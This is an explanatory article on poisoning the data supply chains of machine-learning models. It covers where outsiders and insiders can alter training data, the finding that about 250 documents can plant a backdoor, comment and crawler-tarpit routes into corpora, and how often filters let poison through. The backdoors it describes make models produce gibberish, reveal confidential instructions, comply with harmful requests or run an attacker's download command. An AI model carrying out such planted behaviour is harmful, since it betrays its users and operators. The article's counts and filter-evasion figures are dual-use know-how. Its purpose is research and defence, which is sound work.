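# Attack surfaces in machine-learning data supply chains

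## What is a training-data supply chain, and who can write to it?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Those examples are its training data, and the training-data supply chain is the series of people, organisations and software that handle them before the model learns from them. For a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, the chain begins with the people who write ordinary web pages, most of whom never intended to take part. It then passes through organisations that copy the web, teams that filter the copies, platforms that host the filtered collections, and workers who label the data, and ends with the storage systems and scripts of whoever trains the model.

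The Supply chain matters for security because a model learns its decision logic from data, so an attacker who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. *AI Data Security* (2025) makes this argument in guidance from three US agencies (NSA, CISA and the FBI) and their Australian, New Zealand and British counterparts. An entry point is a place in the chain where someone outside the training team can add, change, remove or reorder data. An attacker may not need to break into anything, because many entry points are open by design, such as forums where strangers are meant to post.

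### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data to make the resulting model behave as the attacker wants. A model can also pick up a falsehood from a page whose author was simply mistaken, but this is not poisoning because it is not deliberate. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of the non-profit's AI security guide, places such cases outside the scope of security, although the effect on the model may be the same.

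Some attackers want to degrade a model's performance indiscriminately, which *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) defines as an untargeted attack. Others mount targeted attacks, which change chosen outputs and leave the rest alone. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, for example, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on web text mixed with passages that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. The models came to assign higher probability to sentences favouring that company.

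A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare word, a phrase or a visual mark. Hershkovitz describes a security camera whose model labels anything with a certain small sticker as a safe object, whether a person, a vehicle or a drone. The camera works normally when there is no sticker, so it passes its tests. Backdoors are therefore much harder to find than untargeted damage, which shows up on everyday inputs.

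Usage of these terms varies. OWASP treats "targeted poisoning" and "backdoor" as synonyms, while Hershkovitz counts the backdoor as one form of targeted attack. Hershkovitz's usage is more helpful here because the Boeing and Airbus experiment was targeted but had no trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has published a taxonomy and glossary for the whole field.

### The stages and their writers

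*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) sorts potential attackers into four groups by their access. All four can write to training data somewhere. Outsiders work through public channels like web pages. Insiders, such as annotators, have legitimate access to internal material. Intermediaries run platforms or maintain software libraries in the supply chain, and end users reach the system only through the finished product.

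| Stage | Who can write to the data | What people at the next stage take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Site owners, commenters, uploaders, the crawler's operator | That the stored page is genuine content |
| Curation | Curators, authors of the filtering software | That whatever passed the filters is fit to learn from |
| Publication or sale | Hub account holders, hub operators, data sellers | That the files match their description |
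| Labelling | Annotators, labelling platforms, models used as labellers | That the labels are honest and competent |
| Storage | Administrators, anyone holding their credentials | That the files are the ones that arrived |
| Loading into training | Engineers, maintainers of scripts and libraries | That the right version loads, complete and in the intended order |
| Feedback after release | Product users | That ratings and conversations are sincere |

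Training data is usually collected with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and stores what each server returns. Common Crawl, a public archive built this way, supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, a recent open text corpus, and all of the documents in two others, DCLM and FineWeb, as Graf and colleagues report. Much of the material on the open web comes from people who do not own the site that hosts it. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a paper on pitfalls in language-model security research, singles out GitHub and Reddit, where anyone can upload anonymously. Site owners have even more freedom, and some now run software that answers crawlers with generated nonsense or with code containing deliberate errors. The content or format of even an honest source may change without notice or a new version number, as Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand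 Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*.

A curation pipeline turns the raw crawl into a corpus. In the typical order that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, software extracts the main text from each page, identifies its language, applies rule-based quality tests and removes near-duplicates. Some pipelines add a trained classifier that scores quality. Outsiders cannot write to the data at this point, but several curators publish their filters, so an attacker can run a draft through them before posting it. Hershkovitz notes that normalisation and deduplication can also remove irregularities that would have revealed the tampering.

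The finished dataset then goes to a buyer or to a dataset hub, a platform such as Hugging Face or Kaggle where anyone can publish and download datasets. One product may depend on several suppliers. OWASP describes a company that fine-tunes another vendor's base model (trains it further on a smaller dataset). The base model's data came from two sources, and a separate firm labelled the data from one of them. The final buyer knows about the early suppliers only through what the later ones chose to pass on.

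Labelling attaches to each example the answer the model should learn, such as the object in a photograph or which of two replies a person prefers. Batzolis and colleagues treat it as a separate stage because the labellers are people with privileged access whose judgements become the data. Models increasingly label data too, and *Chasing Shadows* warns that their errors then enter the dataset as labels.

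During storage and loading, the writers are mostly technical staff and the software they install. An intruder who steals an administrator's password has the same powers as the administrator, and data can also change in transit between systems. Some changes are hard to see because nobody touches a file. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a routing rule or a retry setting in the ingestion software, which can alter the make-up of a training set while the sources and the training code stay the same. They also found that a reference collection of 48 open-source projects, covering the AI stack from data acquisition to deployment, depends on 11,508 further packages. Only some of those packages run near training data, so the count indicates scale but is a poor measure of exposure.

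After a model is released, developers record conversations, star ratings and indirect signals, such as how heavily a user edited an answer, and use some of this data in later training. Users can therefore write to the training data for the next version of the model. OWASP gives an example of abuse in which fake accounts post positive reviews until a recommender system promotes the product.

Hershkovitz calls the whole pipeline "a sequence of trust dependencies". The phrase fits because people at each stage rely on the previous stage's work and can seldom redo it.

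### Integrity, provenance and truth

Three properties could justify that trust. Data has integrity if nobody has changed it since some earlier recording. It has provenance if a record exists of where it came from, who handled it and what they did to it. It is true if its content is correct, for example if a caption describes its picture or code does what its comments describe. People often confuse these properties. The US intelligence community's definition of data integrity, which NSA, CISA and FBI reproduce, makes integrity depend partly on "provenance, pedigree, lineage". It is useful to keep the three separate because the tools that establish one do not establish the others.

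The basic tool for checking integrity is the cryptographic hash, a short, fixed-length string computed from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a different one. For the hash functions now in standard use, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash as the first. An integrity check records a file's hash, computes it again later and compares the two. The recorded hash has to be stored where the attacker cannot write, because otherwise the attacker can replace both the file and its hash.

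Digital signatures address that weakness. The signer uses a secret key and the file's hash to compute a value that nobody without the key could produce, and anyone can check that value with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since it was signed and that someone holding the key signed it. If the key has been stolen, the signature can't show whether the signer was the owner or the thief. The agencies recommend that the original version of a dataset be signed and that whoever revises it sign the revision, which also creates a rudimentary provenance record.

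The main limit of both tools is that they compare current data with an earlier record, so they miss data that was already bad when it was recorded. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a paper on attacks against an audio training pipeline, says that signed pipeline files catch both flipped labels and backdoors, while monitoring overall accuracy catches neither. But signing catches these attacks only if they happen after the files are signed. If an annotator enters wrong labels before then, the signature makes those labels look legitimate.

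Provenance records help identify whom to blame or exclude, provided that they have not been falsified. Batzolis and colleagues point out that an attacker can tamper with provenance records to disguise poisoned data, and that very detailed records may leak information about the infrastructure. Even a perfect record does not establish that the content is sound. Zhang and colleagues traced one page in the released FineWeb corpus to Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. The page's timestamp matched Common Crawl's capture to the second, so its origin is known about as precisely as a web document's can be. Yet its text is gibberish about the Red Sox and the Dutch, which FineWeb's language filter rated as English with a confidence of 0.985.

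Curation does not check whether training data is correct, at least in the public pipelines that Zhang and colleagues reproduced. They examined code from Poison Fountain, a service that generates deliberately faulty training material, and human reviewers found defects in 66.5% of the files they audited. The filters of StarCoder2, a public pipeline for code, let through 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code, because they check the form of a file and the service's files were mostly well formed.

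### A forum comment on its way into a corpus

Suppose someone posts a comment about car repairs on a public forum. Its author can later edit it, a moderator can delete it, and the site owner can rewrite it or serve crawlers something else. If the forum uses an outside company's comment system, that company can change the text as well. At this point there is no trusted original whose hash could be compared with that of a later copy. The US agencies and their partners acknowledge this difficulty for web-crawled data in general.

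A crawler may then visit, unless the site owner has barred it. It stores the raw page, after which the commenter has no direct control. Common Crawl records a hash of what it stored, so later users can check that the archived page has not changed since the capture. Text-extraction software then removes menus and other boilerplate, and may remove the comment too. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, about 72% of planted comments survived this step. Filters then keep or discard the page as a whole, so whether the comment survives depends largely on text the commenter did not write. If a filter discards a page because it is short or in the wrong language, the comment is lost too. Some developers also have a model rewrite the surviving documents, which changes their wording. Graf and colleagues found that roughly two-thirds of planted opinion claims came through such rewriting with their meaning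 intact, while cruder kinds of poison did not.

They express the whole path as a product:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment captured, given that) × P(page not filtered out, given both)

The inclusion probability was about 0.13%. The researchers planted the comments in archived copies of pages to avoid harming live sites, so the figure doesn't account for moderators deleting comments before the crawler arrives. An attacker can make up for the low probability by posting many comments. In experiments that Graf and colleagues cite, about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

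Once the page is in the corpus, the public can no longer change that copy, but the curators, the hub account holder, the storage administrators and the maintainers of the loading software still can. Any of them could alter the comment or add many more like it. Hashes and signatures work well at this stage because there is now a fixed file to compare against.

### A captioned image in a URL-index dataset

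Image collections can take a different route. A URL-index dataset is a published list of web addresses with captions or labels, and each user downloads the pictures separately. LAION-400M, which OWASP cites as an example, stores its images in this way, as pointers. A photograph of a dog with the caption "dog on a beach" could change at these points:

1. Before indexing, the site owner, or a user who can upload to the site, chooses both the picture and the words beside it.
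2. During indexing, the dataset's makers write the address and the caption into their list. Anyone who can edit the list can turn "dog" into "wolf" without touching the picture.
3. On the hub, the account holder can replace the list with a new version.
4. Between indexing and download, whoever controls the web address can put a different picture there. That need not be the original owner, because hosting domains expire and change hands, as the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes.
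5. During download, a compromised network connection or download tool can swap the file, and honest tools often resize it.
6. In the user's own storage and loading scripts, administrators and software can alter the picture, the caption or the pairing between them.

NSA, CISA and FBI advise the makers of such lists to attach a hash of each picture, and users to discard any download that doesn't match its hash. This covers a swap at the fourth point and most of the fifth. It doesn't protect the caption, which is stored in the list, so the list itself needs a hash or signature. Resizing makes even an untampered picture fail the comparison, so the check has to come before any processing. The agencies advise storing each altered copy as a new entry and documenting the change.

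The first point remains vulnerable whatever the user checks, because the makers compute the hash from the picture they find. For web-crawled data, the agencies suggest accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to plant it on all of them. A developer who follows this rule also discards every legitimate picture that appears on only one site.

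## How much poisoned data does an attack need?

The amount of poisoned data an attack needs determines which entry points are worth an attacker's effort. Someone with a dataset-hub account can publish a million poisoned documents almost as easily as ten. Poisoning a corpus through comments on other people's websites is harder. At the 0.13% inclusion probability from Graf and colleagues, an attacker has to post about 190,000 comments to get 250 into the corpus (250 ÷ 0.0013), and about 115 million to get 150,000 in.

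Researchers have expressed the amount of poisoned data an attack needs both as a share of the training data and as a number of documents. Adding clean data protects the model if the attack depends on the share, because the attacker then has to add more poison, but not if it depends on the number.

### The percentage assumption

Early work on pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) used 0.1%. The team trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They argued that 0.1% was realistic because an earlier study had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus they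 drew on, so an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that corpus through Wikipedia alone.

The researchers tried four attacks. Three were backdoors, each with a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth changed the model's preferences and factual claims without a trigger. Every attack except the harmful-requests backdoor still had a measurable effect after ordinary post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. When the researchers repeated the gibberish attack with less poisoned data, it clearly survived post-training at 0.001% of tokens but not at 0.0001%.

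Every model in this study was trained on the same number of tokens, 100 billion. Each percentage of poisoned data therefore corresponded to one fixed amount, and the experiment couldn't show whether the percentage or the amount mattered.

### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated them by enlarging the corpus while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient ratio. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of the eight combinations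 of model and corpus size, they tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, training three models with different random seeds each time, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was again designed to make the models produce gibberish when they saw the trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers gave the models 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the text the models generated next. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, token by token, so random text scores high. When perplexity rose by 50, the output was already visibly damaged.

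The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. In the curves in Anthropic's account of the study, 250 documents raised the smallest model's final perplexity by about 240 and that of the other three by 400 or more. With 500 documents, the final increases were similar across all four models. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity began to rise steeply after they had seen roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

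A count converts to a rate as follows:

poisoning rate = (number of documents × tokens per document) ÷ total training tokens

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. For the smallest model at the standard ratio, the share is 0.0035%, about 22 times as much. The last column of the table below shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to reach the older figure of 0.1%.

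| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

The two studies' results are closer when both are expressed as document counts. The lowest rate at which Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect was 0.001% of 100 billion tokens. That is a million tokens, or as much text as 600 of Souly and colleagues' documents. The rate that didn't clearly work is equivalent to about 60 documents. A threshold between 100 and 250 documents falls between those two figures, although the comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues' earlier study used shorter documents and tested the models after post-training.

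Anthropic argues that the finding helps attackers less than it might seem, because their main difficulty is getting any text into a corpus, and someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could just make that page longer. That is plausible for a site owner, but the study did not test whether one very long page works as well as 250 separate ones.

A second set of experiments gives some reason for doubt. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained public model, Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its training with a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. But when they packed more poison into each batch, the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment, they needed more samples for the same effect. They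 suspect the model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments. When every sample in a batch was poisoned, they needed four batches, or roughly 4,000 samples, for a strong effect. That number was the same whether they started a quarter of the way through the original training, halfway or almost at the end, so it didn't grow as clean data accumulated, but it was far more than 250.

### Fine-tuning

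Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than web corpora, and labellers or contractors often write them, so attackers gain access to them differently. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model released by Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They saw the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the switch into German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

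They fitted an equation to these GPT-3.5 results, in which β is the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the dataset:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Solving for β gives the number of examples needed for a chosen success rate s:

β = ln[ln(n/2) ÷ ln(1/s)] ÷ ln(1/0.9)

Because n is inside two logarithms, it has very little influence. Reaching an 80% success rate takes only about 17% more poison in a dataset of 100,000 examples than in one of 1,000. The researchers caution that other equations could fit the same points, so this one describes their data and shouldn't be treated as a law. Training settings made a larger difference. Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to 16 times its lowest value reduced the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

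*SilentCall* (2026) independently tests a different behaviour, a hidden call to an outside software tool. In 161 fine-tuning runs on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half of the dataset. Installation became common from about 1,000 examples. This supports measuring the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the GPT-3.5 experiments. The results also show how much the threshold depends on the task and the definition of success, which here was a rate of at least 90%.

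The clean examples in these runs also kept the backdoor conditional on the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model tended to misbehave without the trigger too, so a tester could catch it without knowing the trigger. Adding clean data may therefore help an attacker stay hidden.

### Where the number stops applying

The figure of 250 comes from tests of whether raw models would produce gibberish, and further training can weaken this poisoned behaviour. In the Pythia experiments, further training on clean data slowly lowered the attack's success rate, and how quickly it fell depended on how the poison had been mixed in. In the Llama experiments, when all the poison came first, training on 100,000 clean examples brought the rate close to zero.

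Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5, and the same kind of training brought it almost to zero in Pythia. But these examples directly countered the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't target it as precisely. The gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues survived general-purpose post-training, but it used about a million poisoned tokens or more. Whether a backdoor planted with 250 documents would also survive is unknown.

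Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to operate a computer's command line. The backdoor was meant to make the model issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. Its trigger was either a rare string of characters or an ordinary-looking file path. They poisoned only the pretraining data and kept the three later rounds of training clean.

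With 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus poisoned, the largest model produced the command for 92.7% of prompts containing the path and 10.5% of those containing the rare string. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. A single attempt succeeded on average 50.9% of the time with the path and 1.8% with the rare string. Success rose with model size on the same corpus. With the path and 32 attempts, it was 13.1% in the smallest model and 51.9% in the middle one.

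With 250 documents, the success rate was zero in all five runs. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the documents were much shorter. In the 4-billion-parameter experiments, 2,500 of them made up 0.0005% of the corpus, or 200 tokens each. At that length, 250 documents contain about 50,000 tokens, less than a third of the text in the 100 documents that failed in the gibberish experiments. But length can't be the whole explanation. The 2,500 documents contained slightly more text than the 250 that produced gibberish, yet the largest model issued the command for only 1.4% of prompts with the rare string, and the smaller models did so for at most 0.1% with either trigger. A specific command may be harder to learn than gibberish, or the later training may have erased it, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

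One comparison in the study appears to support the view that the percentage of poisoned data matters, not just the number of poisoned documents. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% on a corpus of 40 billion tokens, while the 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.8% on 100 billion. If only the number mattered, the two results should have been similar. But the gap could be partly chance, because each figure comes from a single run. When Hu and colleagues repeated the 0.1% experiment on the 4-billion-parameter model with three seeds, the results ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

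None of these pretraining experiments used a model above 13 billion parameters. Anthropic says it remains unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models or applies to more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. A defender therefore can't treat 250 documents as a safety limit, but the figure is still useful for judging a filter. If an attacker gets 10,000 documents into a raw crawl, a filter that catches 95% leaves 500, enough for the gibberish backdoor at every size tested. The filter would have to catch 99% to leave 100, the number with which the attack failed in the experiments.

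### Beliefs and general damage

A rare backdoor trigger appears almost nowhere in clean text, so little of the training data competes with the poisoned examples, whereas poison meant to plant a belief competes with everything else the corpus contains on the subject. This is a reason to expect that the share of poisoned data matters more for beliefs than for backdoors, and that claims about obscure subjects are easier to plant than claims about familiar ones.

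There is less evidence on this point. Zhang and colleagues planted preferences in 50 product comparisons and falsehoods in 50 factual ones, such as the claim that California is larger than Texas. After post-training, the models were more likely to favour the planted answer to questions they had not seen. The attack needed no trigger, so it could affect any user who asked, but the researchers tested it only at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Graf and colleagues kept the rate fixed while models and corpora grew about twentyfold. The preference stayed roughly stable in the raw models, though it weakened after instruction tuning. Twenty times as much poison therefore did not strengthen the effect, as one would expect if the share of poisoned data matters. But model size also changed, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

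For general damage the share clearly matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted data, at higher rates than backdoor studies use, and compared them with matching clean models. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poisoning rate ε:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

C and a are constants fitted to the measurements. If the amount of poison stays fixed and the corpus doubles, ε halves and the damage falls by a factor of 2^a.

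In the simplest theory, a = 2. A little poison shifts the trained model by an amount proportional to ε. Near the model's best point the loss curve is flat, like the bottom of a bowl, so the damage grows with the square of the shift. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues suggest this is because the data is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful signal. Limiting the influence of such examples keeps poison out but loses some of that signal.

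In a simplified model that can be solved exactly, the exponent also depends on how much data there is. For one choice of tail, a is 1 when data is ample and 1/2 when the amount of data grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Halving the poison would halve the damage in the first case but reduce it by only about 29% in the second. In the actual language models, the fitted exponent changed with model size and training time, so the damage to a much larger model can't be predicted from these runs.

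## How does hostile text get from the open web into a training corpus?

Attackers can post hostile text on sites they don't own, through comment sections, forums and public code repositories. This lets them reach thousands of sites, but they can add only a few lines to each. They can also serve false pages to crawlers from sites they own, where they control every word the crawler receives, but only at their own addresses. Anyone can edit Wikipedia too, but developers usually take it as a dated snapshot, so a hostile edit has to be present when the snapshot is taken.

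### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues estimated a commenter's chances with an analysis they call HALFLIFE, which produced the inclusion probability of 0.13%. They scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive of late 2025 and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. In the archived copies they then replaced real comments with planted ones, which were question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, and processed the pages with the published Dolma 3 tools. The extraction software kept the planted text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of those pages passed all the filters:

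0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead, but the measured factors multiply to 0.13%. Starting from a million crawled pages, the losses look like this:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment system | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | about 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | about 7,000 |
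| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | about 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | about 1,300 |

To get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages. Most pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments (250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055)), which Graf and colleagues consider well within the reach of automated commenting software.

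In practice, the task is probably harder. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 (23%) accepted posts from people without an account. An attacker unwilling to register would have to look through about 820,000 pages to find enough that accept such posts. Some sites also run bot protection that doesn't show in an archived page, and moderators delete spam.

Comment length also matters. A comment of 37.5 words is roughly 50 tokens, while the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680. If the attack's success depends on the total amount of poisoned text, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the corpus to match the 250 documents in those experiments, and would have to post over 200,000 to get that many included. Graf and colleagues did not test whether 250 short comments can plant a backdoor.

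Polishing the planted comments seems to help an attacker little. The team had GPT-4.1 revise them over several rounds, with feedback each time on whether the last version had passed the filters, but the revised comments were not significantly more likely to survive. The filters evaluate whole pages, so a few dozen words rarely change the result and are unlikely to be caught. Choosing pages that are more likely to pass the filters is a more promising strategy, especially when a developer has published its data sources and filters, but nobody has measured how much it would help.

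Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. An attacker would have to comment on every suitable page in the crawl to reach 0.13%, so a real campaign would reach a smaller share.

### Advertisements and rewriting

Advertisements seem unlikely to carry hostile text into Common Crawl, because they load only when a browser runs a page's scripts, and Common Crawl stores pages without running them. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty containers. Advertising would otherwise be another way for outsiders to write on many sites at once, because automated auctions fill ad slots without the site owner approving each ad.

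The team then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser that did run the scripts. Most ad slots now filled, but 76% of them held a frame from another site, whose contents browsers hide from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, all of which was Google's own topic suggestions or stray code, not text from advertisers. Browser makers and ad networks isolate ads for other reasons, so the protection for training data is accidental. It also doesn't cover sponsored articles, which publishers place in the page as ordinary text. The study did not include these.

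Comments reach the extracted text, but some developers then have a model rewrite it. To see what rewriting removes, the team planted four kinds of poison in documents that had already passed the filters and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters remained in 1.2% of documents, a question repeated word for word remained in 1.0%, and claims that one company was better than its rival remained in 65.3%.

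The fourth kind of poison paired harmful answers with a trigger. The answers survived rewriting in 70.0% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%, and other triggers survived no more often. Without the trigger, the text can't plant the intended backdoor, but a model can still learn from the harmful content. Rewriting is therefore useful against backdoors that depend on odd strings but weak against propaganda. It protects only the part of the corpus that a developer rewrites.

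### What planted opinions did to models

Since opinions survived best, Graf and colleagues used them in their training experiments. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter, with poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's chosen company than to the same sentence with the two company names swapped.

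The clean 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the chosen company 52.5% of the time, close to chance. This rose to 63.7% at the lowest poisoning rate and 71.5% at the highest. Instruction tuning, which trains a raw model to answer requests, removed most of the effect. The tuned models preferred the chosen company only 2 to 3 percentage points more often than a clean model given the same tuning. The smallest model kept more of the bias, which fell from 18.6 points before tuning to 7.4 after it at the highest poisoning rate.

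The poison in these runs looked like a chat transcript, which a filter could easily spot. The team also tried versions that looked more like ordinary comments. Poison without question and answer labels worked almost as well in the raw models, but no effect remained in the largest model after tuning.

The fading is fairly good news for people who use tuned chatbots, though it doesn't protect people who build on raw models. The trend with model size is also encouraging. But the fading may depend on how a model is tuned, since the preferences that Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted in models of up to 7 billion parameters survived post-training.

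### Pages made for crawlers

Site owners began serving false pages to crawlers partly because the crawlers were a nuisance. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* reports that a programmer it calls Aaron noticed Facebook's crawler had made more than 30 million requests to his site. A site's robots.txt file lists the pages crawlers should not visit, but crawlers can ignore it. Aaron wanted to give the file "teeth", so he wrote Nepenthes and released it in January 2025.

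Nepenthes is a crawler tarpit. It fills its endless maze of pages with text from a Markov generator, which records which words follow one another in a sample of real text and uses those patterns to produce new text. The resulting paragraphs are meaningless, although they sound plausible for a few words at a time. Aaron warns users that the software is aggressive malware.

A tarpit is mainly meant to waste a crawler's time. Zhang and colleagues, at the German security research centre CISPA, tested this on their own machines with Iocaine, another tarpit. They sent a crawler through an ordinary site of similar page size, and it ran out of pages after 395 requests. In Iocaine, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. A crawler leaves a tarpit like this only if its operator has set a limit.

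Poison Fountain, by contrast, exists to damage models. Participating site owners forward crawlers' requests to a central service, which generates new faulty text or code for each request. The crawler receives this material from the site's address, so blocking the service's own address would not stop it. According to Futurism, an unnamed source told the news site The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. The project seems to depend on very few people. Zhang and colleagues found that its developer wrote 53.6% of the posts in its Reddit forum and announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026.

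To find out whether any of this material reaches training data, the CISPA team searched Common Crawl for eight web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving generated pages. Common Crawl had archived three of them with their false content. Between January and June 2026, it stored 564 distinct documents from these three: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. Of the other five, one blocked AI crawlers, one built its text in the browser, one returned only error messages, one served an ordinary blog and one was not in the archive.

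All three archived addresses belonged to the tools' developers. The only independent Poison Fountain site on the list was the one missing from the archive, so the study has no confirmed case of an ordinary site owner getting Poison Fountain's output into the archive. The researchers also found another 4,353 documents on two sites run by Iocaine's developer that no Reddit post had disclosed, so the count of 564 documents is a minimum.

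An archived page must still pass a dataset's filters to reach a training corpus. Two 2025 crawls captured 36 Nepenthes pages. The team searched the corresponding parts of FineWeb, which contain more than 443 million documents, and found one Nepenthes page, the one about the Red Sox and the Dutch. That is about what one would expect, since the team's reproduction of FineWeb's filters kept 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages.

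### What the filters respond to

Zhang and colleagues ran the tools' output through the filters of three public text corpora, alongside real pages. These are some of the survival rates:

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages modelled on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
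| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The unfiltered pages have a low survival rate partly because only 28% of them are in English. Of those that passed the language test, 33.2% survived FineWeb's filters and 46.8% survived C4's. FineWeb therefore removes Poison Fountain's text more often than ordinary English pages, while C4 removes both at about the same rate.

FineWeb's better result comes mostly from one rule, which requires most words on a page to contain a letter, and has little to do with the errors in the text. The rule accounts for 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain text. Much of that text imitates software manuals, which are full of numbers and symbols, and the rule removes real manuals at an even higher rate. Loosening it to recover the manuals would also let in more Poison Fountain text.

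Classifiers trained to recognise good writing did no better. DCLM's classifier, applied directly, scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above its threshold for keeping a document, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. Small changes in format also had large effects. The researchers rebuilt the blogger's tarpit with their own generated text, and 91.9% of its pages passed FineWeb's filters. Changing only the punctuation reduced the figure to 16.4%, although the text was equally meaningless.

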